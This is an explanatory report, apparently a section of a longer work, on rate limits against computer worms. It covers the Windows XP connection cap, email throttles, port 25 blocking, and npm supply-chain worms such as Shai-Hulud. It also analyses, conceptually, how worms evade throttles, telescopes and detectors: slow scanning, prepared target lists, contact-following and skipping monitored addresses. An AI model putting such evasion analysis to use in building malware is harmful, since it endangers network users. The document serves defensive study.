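Forged sender addresses are a close parallel. A provider can protect victims elsewhere by checking that packets leaving its network carry genuine addresses. NLnet Labs' *DNS Response Rate Limiting as implemented in NSD* (2012) calls this check the real fix for attacks that bounce forged requests off DNS servers, but says too few networks had adopted it. NLnet Labs instead added a rate limit to its own DNS server software.

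The incentive is much stronger when one organisation owns all the machines. A company or army that contains a worm in one part of its network protects the rest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the Dynamic Quarantine of Worms programme, which Route Fifty's *Project looks at ways to hunt worms* (2005) describes as an effort to develop an integrated system for military networks. DARPA's director had told Congress that the existing defences of those networks were no longer adequate against worms.

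A machine can also limit its inbound traffic, which protects its owner directly. Jamil and Chen found that throttling in both directions can be much more effective than throttling outbound traffic alone. If each limit lets a tenth of the scans through, outbound limits on every machine slow a worm tenfold, and limits in both directions slow it a hundredfold. If only half of the machines are covered, adding the inbound limit hardly changes the worm's overall growth, but machines that have it still receive only a tenth as many scans.

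An inbound limit is harder to build, though. Weaver and colleagues note that early in an outbreak, a site may receive only one scan from each infected machine outside, which looks the same as an ordinary first contact. A device could stop these scans by refusing all new connections to the port being scanned, but visitors could then no longer reach a public web server on that port.

Vendors and providers can also make the decision for the owner. A limit that is on by default covers people who would never have installed one, and it causes little disruption on each machine if the settings are loose enough. In 2004, Microsoft added a default cap on half-open connections to Windows XP, and email providers limit how much their customers can send. A default in the operating system covers far more machines than a separate product, but a provider's limit is harder for a worm to remove.

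In 2010, Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that internet providers quarantine infected computers. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) describes the plan, in which the provider would also clean and update the computer so that it could rejoin the internet. Schneier points out that private networks already had products that admitted only patched computers with up-to-date antivirus software. A company can require that of its own staff, but an internet provider would have to pay for repairs to computers it doesn't own, and would risk losing a customer each time it cut one off by mistake.

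## What did the Windows XP cap on half-open connections do?

In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which limited each machine to ten half-open outgoing TCP connections at a time. A half-open connection is one that the machine has requested but the other machine has not yet answered. The limit was on by default, and in 2009 Microsoft turned it off in newer versions of Windows.

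### The cap, the queue and event 4226

Andersen and Abella (2004) describe the change in Microsoft's documentation, *Part 2: Network Protection Technologies*. Once a machine reached the limit, Windows put further connection attempts in a queue and released them "at a fixed rate". Andersen and Abella expected no delays in normal use, when programs connect to machines that exist and answer. They don't give the limit, but users soon found that it was ten on XP, and Microsoft's *Notable Changes in Windows Server 2008 SP2 and Windows Vista SP2* gives the same number for those later systems.

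When the cap took effect, Windows recorded event 4226 in the system log. The message in Microsoft's *Event ID 4226* states that the machine has reached a security limit on simultaneous connection attempts, but doesn't identify the program responsible. In 2008, Alphons van der Heijden published a small tool on CodeProject that listed the running programs and their connections whenever the event appeared. The event appeared after a few hours of browsing, and the tool traced it to Internet Explorer, which was loading a badly configured Dutch social networking site. Ordinary browsing could therefore trigger the event, so it was weak evidence of a worm.

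The cap limited Windows to ten pending connection attempts at any moment, so the rate of new attempts depended on how quickly earlier ones succeeded or failed. A connection stopped counting towards the cap as soon as the other machine answered, so a computer could still have hundreds of established connections. Many people thought that Windows now allowed only ten connections in total, which a mailing-list reply, *Re: rsync + xp sp2 failing* (2004), corrected within weeks. Philip (2008), in *Windows Vista tcpip.sys connection limit patch for Event ID 4226*, wrongly describes the XP limit as ten attempts per second.

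### One scan every two seconds

Most scans of random addresses get no answer. In its analysis of the Conficker worm, CAIDA expects a Windows machine to send three SYN packets before giving up on such an address. With the usual waits of 3, 6 and 12 seconds, each attempt takes 21 seconds to fail, the same time Zou and colleagues reported for Code Red. A cap of ten pending attempts therefore allows about 0.48 scans a second (10/21). Extra scanning threads don't raise this rate because they all share the same cap.

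A server that answers might do so in a tenth of a second, and ten places then allow 100 connections a second. If a share f of attempts gets no answer and the rest take a tenth of a second, the highest sustained rate is

10 / (21f + 0.1(1 − f))

| Attempts that get no answer | Attempts a second |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 5% | 8.7 |
| 30% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.95 |
| All | 0.48 |

The cap thus penalises failed connections without recording which hosts a machine has contacted. A random scanner is close to the bottom row. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* cites an experiment in which only 0.4% of connections to the web port at random addresses succeeded. Some of the failed connections would have been refused immediately, which frees their places early, so the real rate would be slightly above 0.48.

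But the cap doesn't take past failures into account, so a machine could keep failing at the maximum rate indefinitely, which comes to about 41,000 failed connections a day. The same paper describes limiters that tolerate a short burst of failures but hold down a machine's long-term average.

The next table compares the XP cap with the virus throttle's release rate of one new address a second, assuming that every infected machine has the limit and that nobody cleans any of them. The 8.5 seconds for Slammer is the published doubling time:

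| Limit | Code Red scans a second | Code Red doubles every | Slammer doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 23 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| One new address a second | 1 | 2.3 hours | 11 hours |
| Ten half-open TCP connections | 0.48 | 4.8 hours | 8.5 seconds |

Under the cap, Code Red would have taken about three days to infect half of its victims, rather than the roughly six hours it took. An infected machine would have needed seven hours on average to find one victim, so the outbreak would have died out if owners had cleaned their machines faster than that. Unlike the original virus throttle, the cap never cut a machine off, so somebody had to read the log or notice the infection some other way.

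The cap would not have slowed Slammer, which spread over UDP and so never created half-open connections. Service Pack 2 did restrict UDP packets with forged sender addresses, but Slammer didn't need to forge its address.

Both worms also infected many servers, and the XP cap did not cover Microsoft's server systems of the time. Microsoft's *Transmission Control Protocol/Internet Protocol (TCP/IP)* lists the networking changes in the first service pack for Windows Server 2003, and an outbound cap is not among them. It does describe a defence against floods of incoming half-open connections, which is easy to confuse with the XP limit.

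### Does the estimate match Microsoft's account?

The figure of 0.48 assumes that Windows released a queued attempt whenever one of the ten places became free. A guide for file sharers, *Maximum Half-Open TCP Connections*, describes the queue roughly this way. Andersen and Abella mention a "fixed rate", which sounds more like a timer, but they don't give the rate.

The two accounts agree only if the timer released connection attempts slowly. If Windows had released one attempt per second and each took 21 seconds to fail, 21 would have been pending at once, more than twice the cap. To keep a scanner at ten pending attempts, the timer could release at most ten every 21 seconds, which is again about one every two seconds. Van der Heijden's description on CodeProject supports this reading, because in it the fixed rate serves to limit the number of incomplete connections. On this reading, that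 rate is the maximum, and the actual rate may have been lower.

A user's report is also consistent with this. SlightlyLoony (2009) wrote on the forum of the software company ServiceNow that a network inventory program ran more than 100 times slower on a machine with the cap. If the capped rate was 0.48 attempts a second, the program would normally have made about 50 a second or more, which is plausible for a port scanner. But the report doesn't include any rates, so it isn't enough to determine how the queue worked.

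The estimate also assumes that the worm waits the full 21 seconds on each attempt. If it gave up after three seconds, and giving up freed the slot, it could make 3.3 scans a second. The cap would then have slowed a worm like Code Red by less than half. A worm scanning a crowded local network would also have done better, because a machine that quickly accepts or refuses a connection frees the slot.

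### Scanners and file sharing

Andersen and Abella warned that port scanners might run more slowly under the cap. They advised anyone affected to stop the program whose connections were failing. Fyodor (2004), who wrote the network scanner Nmap, complained in *Windows XP SP2* that Microsoft was crippling Windows for legitimate users when it should have been keeping attackers out, and that attackers could scan from Linux instead.

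A related change caused more trouble for Nmap. Service Pack 2 stopped programs from sending TCP packets through raw sockets, which let a program build its own packets. Andersen and Abella give denial-of-service attacks and forged addresses as the reasons. The restriction also protected the cap, because a worm that built its own packets could otherwise have scanned without opening connections in the usual way. Within days, Fyodor had a version of Nmap that avoided the restriction, and the cap did not affect its default scan. But he wrote in 2005 that the cap "substantially degrades" a simpler type of scan that uses ordinary connections.

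Network administrators had similar problems. One reported in *XP SP2* (2004), a thread on HP's support forum, that a monitoring server running on XP had logged the connection-limit event and produced an error at ten every morning since the upgrade.

Most of the surviving complaints are about file sharing. A file-sharing program works through a list of other users' computers, many of which have gone offline since the list was made. If half the computers don't answer, the program can make 0.95 attempts a second by the formula above, only twice as many as a worm, so the cap did little to separate the two. The cap applied to the whole machine, so a browser's requests presumably had to wait in the same queue.

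Whether the cap slowed downloads is much less clear. TorrentFreak's *optimize vista for bittorrent emule p2ptv* claims only that it could cause slowdowns in certain situations. Van der Heijden argued that download speed depends on how fast other users upload, and that popular programs such as eMule and uTorrent already kept within the limit. He had seen no proof that lifting the limit helped. User comments on SpeedGuide are weak evidence either way. One user wrote that web pages loaded faster after a patch, and another that the connection had slowed from 400 to 60 Kb/s until the patch was removed.

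### Patches, and a worm that removed the cap

By 26 August 2004, 17 days after Microsoft published its description of the cap, Fyodor had linked to an unofficial patch that changed it. The patch, by a programmer known as LvlLord, replaced part of Windows' networking code. Ray (2007) says in *Re: Graphing* that it raised the limit from 10 to 50, which would allow a random scanner about 2.4 attempts a second.

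The patch did not work on Windows Vista, which had its own cap. Philip gives limits from 2 in the cheapest edition to 25 in the most expensive, but Microsoft's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009) gives 10 for Vista with its first service pack. New patches appeared for Vista, and on 64-bit machines Philip's instructions required users to turn off the check that drivers carry a valid signature. Some people therefore made their own computers less secure to remove a cap that mainly protected other people's.

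Worms could remove the cap too, a weakness it shared with HP's throttle. By 2009, the Neeris worm, whose earliest samples date from May 2005, had acquired the same Windows exploit as Conficker. ITPro's *Microsoft warns of copycat Conficker worm* lists changes to the system's networking code among the two worms' shared features. Jireh Sanico specified, in an analysis reposted in *Remove Neeris.Worm.gen!c* (2011), that Neeris could remove the connection throttling from XP machines with Service Pack 2.

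Mike Nice (2004), in *Re: SP2 and NMAP*, objected at the start that once malware is installed, "it's too late". That is true for the owner of the infected machine, but an outbound limit is meant to protect everyone else. Neeris is a more serious objection because it removed that protection.

### Removal in 2009

Microsoft kept the cap in Windows XP but turned it off by default in Service Pack 2 for Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008. Administrators of those systems could turn the old limit of ten half-open outgoing connections back on.

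Neither of Microsoft's two documents on the change gives a reason. Philip attributes the change to application compatibility, citing a discussion on Microsoft's TechNet forum. This explanation fits the complaints but is second-hand, and it leaves open whether Microsoft thought the cap had worked against worms.

### Did it slow any worms?

No published study appears to have isolated the cap's effect, and doing so was difficult because Microsoft released the cap in a service pack with other security changes. The service pack turned on an improved firewall by default, which blocked unsolicited traffic to the port that Conficker later attacked. The service pack also rejected most anonymous remote procedure calls, which some worms had used to break in, and disabled the Messenger service. About a year later, Garms, a Microsoft representative, told eWeek that the company had seen "an immediate benefit"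 from the firewall against malware that exploits network flaws, and that the vast majority of the service pack's users had turned on automatic updates.

The firewall and the updates reduced the number of vulnerable machines, N, while the cap reduced the scan rate, s. Early growth depends only on the product of N and s, so we could not tell from a slower outbreak after 2004 which change was responsible. The people who lifted the cap are not a useful comparison group because they were mostly file sharers and differed from other users in many ways.

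Measuring the scan rates of individual infected machines would have separated the two effects. A /8 telescope would receive about 160 attempts a day from a machine held to 0.48 random scans a second, enough to estimate that machine's rate to within about 8%. If the cap was working, infected XP machines should have clustered around or below that rate, and machines without the cap should have scanned faster.

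## Did email rate limits and port 25 blocking stop mass-mailing worms?

The cap on half-open connections would hardly have slowed a worm that spreads by email, because mail servers answer when a machine connects to them. A mass-mailing worm sends copies of itself as attachments to addresses it finds on the infected computer, so it doesn't need to scan for targets, and most of its messages can reach real people. Often the recipient has to open the attachment before the worm can run.

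The simpler kind of mass-mailing worm makes the user's own email program send the copies. By 2004 most mass-mailing worms carried their own mail program, called an SMTP engine after the protocol that delivers email. *Addressing SMTP-based Mass-Mailing Activity Within Enterprise Networks*, by Whyte, van Oorschot and Kranakis, compares the two routes. Normally, an email program hands a message to its organisation's mail server, which looks up the recipient's mail server in DNS (an MX lookup) and delivers the message there. A machine infected with a worm that has an SMTP engine does the MX lookup itself and connects directly to the recipient's server, bypassing its organisation's mail server.

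### Sobig.F and MyDoom

Sobig.F appeared in August 2003. According to eWEEK, the mail-filtering company MessageLabs trapped more than a million copies within 24 hours and called it the fastest-spreading email virus on record. MyDoom followed on 26 January 2004. Swoyer (2004) reported in *MyDoom Spreads Rapidly, but Corporate IT Well Prepared* that Symantec had logged 2,500 submissions of MyDoom by the next morning, compared with 1,800 in a single day for Sobig.F.

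InternetNews' *MyDoom Leads Damaging January Attacks* gives an estimate of 450,000 to 500,000 infected computers, more than Code Red's 359,000. It also quotes the antivirus company Central Command, which found MyDoom in one of every six emails at its peak and Sobig.F in one of every eight. Whyte and colleagues put MyDoom's peak at one in twelve. The two MyDoom figures probably differ because companies count only the mail they handle.

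Peaks like these were brief. InternetNews' *The Deadly Duo* (2004) reports that the filtering company Postini found viruses in 61.2 million of 4.6 billion messages in March 2004, or one in 75. A newer worm, NetSky, accounted for 85% of the infected messages.

Sobig also turned infected machines into spam relays. MessageLabs claimed that more than 66% of all spam was passing through machines taken over by Sobig or a similar worm, MiMail. Much of the later effort against direct mailing was therefore aimed at spam, which makes its results hard to use as evidence about worms.

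### Why large address books matter

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped the network that a mass-mailing worm would use at a large university. They collected address books from a system with 27,841 users and kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the past 90 days. Only 4,581 of these had an address book, which listed an average of 12.45 other people in the group.

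The researchers assumed the worst case, in which every recipient opens the attachment. An outbreak that took hold would then reach between 9,108 and 9,132 people, about 54% of the network. Most of the rest had no links to the others.

Averaged over everybody, including those without address books, a user listed 3.38 others. But that average understates how well the worm would spread. People who appear in many address books receive more copies, and they also tend to have large address books themselves. Weighting each person's entries by the number of books that list that person gives an average of about 16. (The paper's expected reciprocity of 0.00095, multiplied by its 57,029 links, gives 54, and dividing by 3.38 gives 16.)

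If a fraction x of recipients open the attachment, the reproduction number is therefore about 16x, and an outbreak can grow once more than 6% of recipients open it. If well-known people did not tend to have large address books, the threshold would be 30%. Both thresholds are slightly too low because some copies go to people who already have the worm.

Protecting users at random, which Newman and colleagues considered roughly equivalent to the way people installed antivirus software, barely reduced the largest possible outbreak. Protecting the 10% of users in the network with the largest address books almost eliminated it, but that meant protecting about 1,700 people, more than a third of those who had an address book. Two years later, the same three researchers and Williamson (Balthrop and colleagues) wrote that 10% was probably too many for such a strategy to work.

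Address books also give an incomplete picture of the network. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* points out that the university data omit mailing lists, which can add a great many links, and that most email worms collect addresses from anywhere on the computer. In *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt studied a network of email traffic in which a few people had a very large number of contacts. The epidemic threshold in such a network is very low or absent, although they thought this structure also pointed to effective countermeasures.

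### The email throttle

A throttle limits every sender, so nobody has to identify the well-connected ones in advance. In Virus Bulletin (2003), Williamson and three colleagues at HP suggested that an email throttle keep a working set of about 20 recent addresses and allow one new address every ten minutes. The web version allowed one new address a second, 600 times the email rate. They thought the outgoing mail server was the logical place for the email throttle.

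A message to a whole department resembles a worm's output, so the throttle needs a separate rule for it. In their patent, Williamson and colleagues give each user an allowance that works as follows:

1. The allowance rises by one for every minute in which the user sends nothing, up to 25.
2. If a message has no more recipients than the allowance, it goes to all of them at once, and the allowance drops to zero.
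3. If it has more, the throttle sends as many copies as the allowance permits and releases the rest at one a minute.

Messages to single recipients go through an ordinary throttle that keeps a record of four recent addresses and allows one new address a minute. When the queue of waiting messages passes a threshold, the user gets a warning. At a higher threshold, the throttle stops outgoing mail, but incoming mail still arrives so that the user can receive instructions for lifting the block.

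A user who has been away for half an hour can write to 20 colleagues without delay. If a worm then tries to mail 100 people, all 100 copies wait. But a worm that first sends nothing for 25 minutes can mail 25 people at once, twice the number in the average address book at the university.

The Virus Bulletin article says throttling should work better against email worms than against scanning worms. On a machine without a throttle, an email worm does less damage because it runs out of addresses, while a scanning worm can keep finding victims for as long as it runs. However, the article's tests used only scanning worms. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* says earlier work had shown that throttling works well for email.

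The throttle may also slow an outbreak very little, because the delay it adds can be short compared with the time people take to open attachments. Suppose that recipients open an attachment eight hours after it arrives, on average (an invented figure). At one new address every ten minutes, a worm needs two hours to mail 12 people, which delays each copy by about an hour on average. The time from one infection to the next rises only from eight hours to nine. The throttle does far more against a worm that has collected hundreds of addresses, because the queue soon grows long enough to stop the machine's mail.

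Within a year, administrators could try the idea on the Sendmail mail server with *vthrottle-0.53.tar.gz* (Nazario, 2004), which had a whitelist for users with good reason to send more email.

Another approach, described in *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behaviour*, was to learn which groups of people each user usually emailed and combine this with the user's sending rate. At its best, the detector caught nearly 99% of simulated worm messages and wrongly flagged 0.38% of messages with attachments. The experiments used mail from only 15 people.

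### Worms that bypass the mail server

A throttle on a mail server cannot limit a worm that sends mail without using that server. *A study of mass-mailing worms* (Wong et al., 2004) analyses the outgoing traffic of a college campus during the Sobig and MyDoom outbreaks. As Whyte and colleagues summarise the results, infected machines changed their DNS and TCP activity in ways that a detector might use, but defences that monitor mail servers would not work well because the worms had their own SMTP engines. Wong and colleagues thought that monitoring DNS servers deserved more study as a way to slow such worms.

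Whyte and colleagues built and tested the MX-lookup detector they had earlier proposed. When a machine other than a known mail server makes an MX lookup, the detector blocks only that machine's outgoing and incoming mail connections. The lookup has to happen before mail is sent, so the detector can act before the first infected message leaves.

To see how often healthy machines would trigger it, they recorded a week of DNS traffic in a university department with about 300 client machines. Only five made any MX lookups:

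| Machine | MX lookups | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's machine | 1,691 | Testing a spam filter |
| User's machine | 14 | A misconfigured scheduled task |
| Three other machines | 5 in total | Unknown |

That false alarm rate is very low for a network with so many kinds of software, although one department in one week is a small sample. The detector also depends on the worm making its own lookups, so it would miss a worm that returned to the older method of sending through the user's email program.

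### Blocking port 25

Mail servers accept messages from each other on port 25. An internet provider can stop direct mailing by blocking its customers' connections to that port on other networks. Customers can still send mail, but only through a mail server that checks their username and password, and that server can count and limit their messages. Port 25 blocking therefore forces a worm to use the only route where an email throttle can work.

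The industry's standard advice is M3AAWG's *Best Common Practices for Managing Port 25 for IP Networks* (2005), which the group, an association that works against messaging abuse, updated in 2023. Its main recommendations to providers are:

- Accept customers' mail on ports 465 and 587, and require authentication.
- Let customers reach those two ports on other networks too, so that they can use a different mail service.
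- Block port 25 for every machine except approved mail servers.
- Block traffic arriving from port 25 on other networks, unless it is going to an approved server.
- Make sure that every machine sends only from its own address.

The last two rules deal with spammers who send packets through one network with a forged source address from a second network, which receives the replies.

The block doesn't affect most customers, because webmail and ordinary email programs don't need port 25. It affects people who run their own mail servers, and M3AAWG recommends exceptions for responsible operators. M3AAWG also suggests that providers could sell direct access as a premium service, which would mean charging these customers extra for something they already had.

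A provider has more reason to install this limit than to install most of the outbound limits described earlier. Infected machines slow their owners' connections, and M3AAWG says that a single support call can cost the provider a month or more of revenue from that customer. Other networks may also refuse all mail from a provider whose customers send spam.

### Did the block stop the worms?

M3AAWG reports that the practices led to "an effective reduction" in spam from the networks that adopted them, with no appreciable loss of customers. It gives no figures, and it is assessing its own advice. Its claim is also about spam rather than infections. A port 25 block stops direct mail from both worms and spammers, but worms can still arrive from elsewhere, so a provider that sends less spam may not have fewer infections.

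The recommendations came out after Sobig.F and MyDoom had spread, so they cannot explain why those outbreaks ended. Email worms were still common three years later, when Chatzis and Pujol (2008), in *Email Worm Mitigation by Controlling the Name Server Response Rate*, wrote that existing network defences had "rather meagre results" against them. They were proposing a new defence and so had some reason to criticise the old ones, but their assessment suggests that port 25 blocking had not solved the problem by then.

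Partial coverage is one likely reason. In the university network, a worm would have an R of about 4 if a quarter of recipients opened its attachment. If infections were spread evenly, blocks would have to cover three-quarters of the infected machines to bring R down to 1.

Better filtering of incoming mail could also have reduced the spread, with or without a port block, because fewer recipients would have had the chance to open the attached file. Swoyer reported that MyDoom had a fairly low success rate against corporate servers that administrators had already hardened against similar attacks.

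Attackers also adapted. In *Time to check the rate limits on your mail servers* (Dillon, 2005), a network operator described an arms race in which botnet builders were trying to send mail through the same channels as customers' email programs. eWEEK's *Rate Limiting as an Anti Spam Tool* mentions reports of worms that guessed weak passwords to use authenticated servers. A worm could often get the username from the email address, and many people chose passwords such as "password" or the name of their provider. Once the worm had a working account, the only remaining limit was the one the mail server applied.

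Some providers also left port 25 open. M3AAWG accepts in *Methods for Sharing Dynamic IP Address Space Information with Others* (2008) that some cannot close it, at least in the short term. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, writes in *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet* that port 25 abuse has resurfaced after the industry thought it had solved the problem in 2005. It has found that mobile networks are among the sources because they left the port open.

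### Sending limits today

Large mail services, including Google's and Microsoft's, now limit how many messages each account can send. Nylas' *Send email at scale*, a guide for software developers, puts the limit at about 500 messages a day for a personal Gmail account and 2,000 for a Google Workspace account, the paid version for organisations.

These caps are looser than HP's throttle over short periods, because they allow an account to send its whole daily quota in a burst. The table assumes one message per recipient, all of them new, and leaves out HP's allowance for group mail and its queue alarms:

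| Limit | New addresses a day | Time to mail 12 people | Time to mail 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP, one every ten minutes | 144 | 2 hours | 3.5 days |
| HP, one a minute | 1,440 | 12 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Personal Gmail account | 500 | No added delay | No added delay |
| Google Workspace account | 2,000 | No added delay | No added delay |

A daily cap works like a scan budget that resets every day. If 5% of the people who receive an email worm become infected, the largest safe budget is 20 recipients in total, compared with 11,930 addresses for Code Red. At that infection rate, a worm that mailed 500 people would have an R of 25. Most address books at the university were too small for the worm to get near the cap, but a spammer would need 2,000 personal Gmail accounts to send a million messages in a day.

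## Which worms escape rate-based detection, and what does it cost them?

The detectors and limits described so far rely on a few properties of worms like Code Red and Slammer. Such worms are fast, most of their contacts fail, nearly all of their contacts are new, and they pick addresses at random, so unused addresses receive a fair sample of their scans. An author can change any of these properties, but each change has a price. The table shows which defences still work against a worm that changes only one:

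| Worm | Virus throttle | Failed-connection test | Missing-lookup detector | Telescope | Scan budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans at random, but slowly | No | Yes | Yes | Late | Yes |
| Has a prepared list of targets | Only if one copy contacts many machines | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spreads only along its host's existing contacts | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scans at random, but avoids monitored addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

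### Slow worms

A worm that makes no more than one scan a second never fills a virus throttle's queue. The logistic equation gives the price. Starting from one infected machine, a random scanner reaches half of N vulnerable machines after a time of ln(N − 1)/K, where K = sN/2^32. For N = 360,000, the logarithm is 12.8:

| Scans from each infected machine | Average time to find a victim | Doubling time | Time to reach half |
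|---|---|---|---|
| One a second | 3.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 42 hours |
| One a minute | 8.3 days | 5.7 days | 106 days |
| Ten an hour | 50 days | 34 days | 21 months |

A worm that sends one scan a second could still infect half of its victims over a weekend. If it sends one a minute, the outbreak dies out as long as owners clean infected machines within 8.3 days on average, and patching has time to slow the spread. Owners had patched about a third of Code Red's victims within two weeks. In that time, the number of machines infected by the one-scan-a-minute worm would double a little over twice.

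Scanning slowly also doesn't hide failed connections. Schechter and colleagues' sequential test flags a machine after ten failures in a row, so at one scan a minute it would flag an otherwise idle machine in about ten minutes. While somebody is using the machine, each successful new contact cancels nearly two failures. To avoid detection then, the worm would have to scan about as rarely as the user contacts new hosts, which might put it in the last row of the table, and its failures would still accumulate overnight.

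A worm can also be inconspicuous by spreading fast and then stopping. Infected machines usually keep scanning long after an outbreak has peaked, which is how many owners and network operators find them. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that one laboratory confirmed attacks from 139,000 different Code Red hosts in the months after July 2001. *Self-Stopping Worms* (Ma, Voelker and Savage, 2005) shows that copies of a worm can each estimate when few targets are left and stop scanning, without coordinating. But a worm that stops misses vulnerable machines that come online later. It also has to scan as usual while it spreads, so an early-warning system has the same evidence of it as of any other worm.

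### Worms with a prepared list

A flash worm starts with a list of vulnerable machines and divides it among its copies. Almost all of its connections succeed, so there are few failures for a detector to count, and it sends no packets to unused addresses. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated a version of Slammer with a list of a million machines. It infected 95% of them in 510 milliseconds, about the time a packet would take to cross the internet five times at the average of 103 milliseconds per crossing. It reached 99% in 1.2 seconds. A TCP version took 1.3 seconds to reach 95% because of the handshake.

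Congestion would not have slowed the worm as it slowed Slammer, because the total traffic was only about 10 gigabits a second, compared with Slammer's peak of 165. But Nicol (2006) points out in *Top speed of flash worms revisited* that the result depends on the attacker finding and using hosts with a lot of spare bandwidth, including a first machine with a 750-megabit link.

That first machine contacts more than 9,000 others in a fraction of a second, so a virus throttle on it would stop the outbreak. This is little protection, because the attacker chooses which machine to start from. If each copy infects only two others, no machine contacts enough hosts to trigger a throttle, but the worm needs 19 generations to reach a million machines. Even with a throttle on every machine, two new contacts take at most about two seconds, so the outbreak would last under a minute.

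The price is fragility. Lists go out of date as owners patch or replace machines, and if one listed machine is no longer vulnerable, every machine that should have caught the worm from it escapes too. The formula in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* gives these results:

| Listed machines no longer vulnerable | Share infected in two generations | Share infected in 19 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 40% |
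| 10% | 81% | 15% |
| 20% | 64% | 2% |

Sending duplicate copies by different routes recovers some of this loss. With 20% of the list out of date, the 19-generation worm would then reach about half of its intended targets.

The list probably also contains honeypots, because an attacker can't easily tell them from real machines. According to the 2004 paper, honeypots should expose even a flash worm whose copies each contact only one new victim an hour. A detector that looks for repeated content across a network should notice a fast flash worm. Responding is harder, because a honeypot that detects the worm has less than a second to warn everybody else. The paper therefore suggests that networks delay suspicious traffic until a detector has finished analysing it.

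A detector that flags connections made without a DNS lookup can also catch a worm that uses a list of numeric addresses. A device that blocks such connections could stop the worm from leaving a site, but not from spreading inside it.

Nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild by 2004, although Witty had apparently started from a short list. The paper advised defenders to keep attackers from getting lists of vulnerable machines.

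### Worms that follow existing contacts

A worm can also wait for its host to contact other machines in normal use, and infect them over those connections. Staniford and colleagues called this a contagion worm. In their example, an infected web server infects the browsers of its visitors, and each browser infects the next vulnerable server that its user visits. The worm doesn't make its host contact any additional machines, so a throttle on new contacts has no unusual traffic to limit. Honeypots don't help much either, because hardly anybody visits them in normal use.

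Such a worm can't control how fast it spreads, and it needs a flaw in both the server and the browser. On file-sharing networks, one flaw can be enough because every machine runs the same kind of program. At a large university in November 2001, 5,800 machines running KaZaA, a popular file-sharing program, exchanged data with 9 million different outside addresses, or at least 1,550 per machine on average. A worm that started on all 5,800 could therefore have reached roughly 9 million machines within a month, provided that one flaw affected them all. It would probably have spread faster, since newly infected machines would also have passed it on.

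A scan budget fails here too, because if half of a machine's contacts are vulnerable, the largest safe budget is two scans, compared with 11,930 for Code Red.

A worm that follows contacts can spread quickly if it starts the conversations itself. Hindocha and Chien estimated that instant-messaging worms could infect 500,000 machines in 6 to 157 seconds. However, the messaging throttle can detect a worm that messages a whole buddy list.

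### Worms that avoid monitored addresses

Skipping a known network telescope barely changes a random scanner's speed. A telescope contains no vulnerable machines, so leaving out a /8 makes the search about 0.4% more efficient. The attacker does have to find out which addresses are monitored, which is easy for a large telescope but much harder for unused addresses scattered through ordinary networks. An attacker who skips every network that might contain a monitor gives up the vulnerable machines in those networks.

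Hidden monitors tend to be small, though. By the time a random scanner has infected 1% of its victims, the San Diego telescope would have received about 109,000 scans, but the 336 cloud addresses that Kempen and colleagues rented would have received three or four. Those few scans might be enough to capture a copy of the worm, if something at those addresses answers, but they are far too few to measure its growth.

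### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, is the clearest current case of a worm that spreads without scanning. It spreads through npm, a registry from which JavaScript developers download packages of reusable code. When somebody installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for publishing credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages, which other developers then download.

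Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that the attacker used a language model to help write the code. Most of the worm's network traffic as it spreads looks like normal development work, because developers' computers routinely connect to npm and the code host GitHub.

The first wave, in September, compromised about 180 packages, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). In November, attackers uploaded almost 500 infected packages over three days, so the number of packages rose less than threefold. CyberScoop reported that the November wave had exposed more than 26,000 repositories (code projects) on GitHub, but the worm itself had probably created many of them to publish stolen credentials. Hackread's figure of hundredfold growth compares packages in September with repositories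 in November.

Later waves spread faster at the start. Unit 42 reports that on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes. They had entered through a single project's automated build system, so this figure shows how fast one infected source published files rather than how fast the worm spread from one victim to the next. The worm's source code became public the next day, and other attackers soon copied it.

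ChainDrop followed in August 2026. Unit 42 (2026) counted over 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives the security company Aikido's count of at least 868 packages in 1,381 versions. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the packages' combined installs at over two billion a month, which measures their popularity rather than how far the worm spread. Unit 42 detected the worm running in 10 separate environments, which is a minimum because it includes only what one company could observe.

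These totals show that the method keeps working, but calculating a doubling time would require an hourly count of compromised accounts. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks went from novel to ordinary during 2026.

The worm's weakness is that it depends on a central registry, which can delete every infected version and cancel the stolen credentials. Each new version is also public, with a timestamp and an account name. Even so, the November uploads began on a Friday, and a researcher at Aikido first noticed them late on Sunday.

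### What a registry or code host could limit

For a package worm, R is roughly the number of other publishers who install an infected account's packages before the registry removes them. If two publishers an hour installed them (an invented figure), the registry would have half an hour to keep R at 1. Limits on publishing can reduce the number of installs or allow more time for removal:

- **Releases per account.** A cap of two packages an hour would have spread the 42 packages of May 2026 over 21 hours. Some projects legitimately release dozens of related packages together, so they would need an exception, perhaps with a person confirming each batch.
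- **A waiting period.** The registry could hold each new version for a day before offering it to everyone, while scanners examine it. This resembles the proposal to delay suspicious traffic, but the delay does less harm because few developers need a new version within hours. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route.
- **Narrower credentials.** A credential that can publish only one package acts like a contact budget. Expiry dates help as well, and npm set a deadline of 9 December 2025 for revoking its old type of access token.
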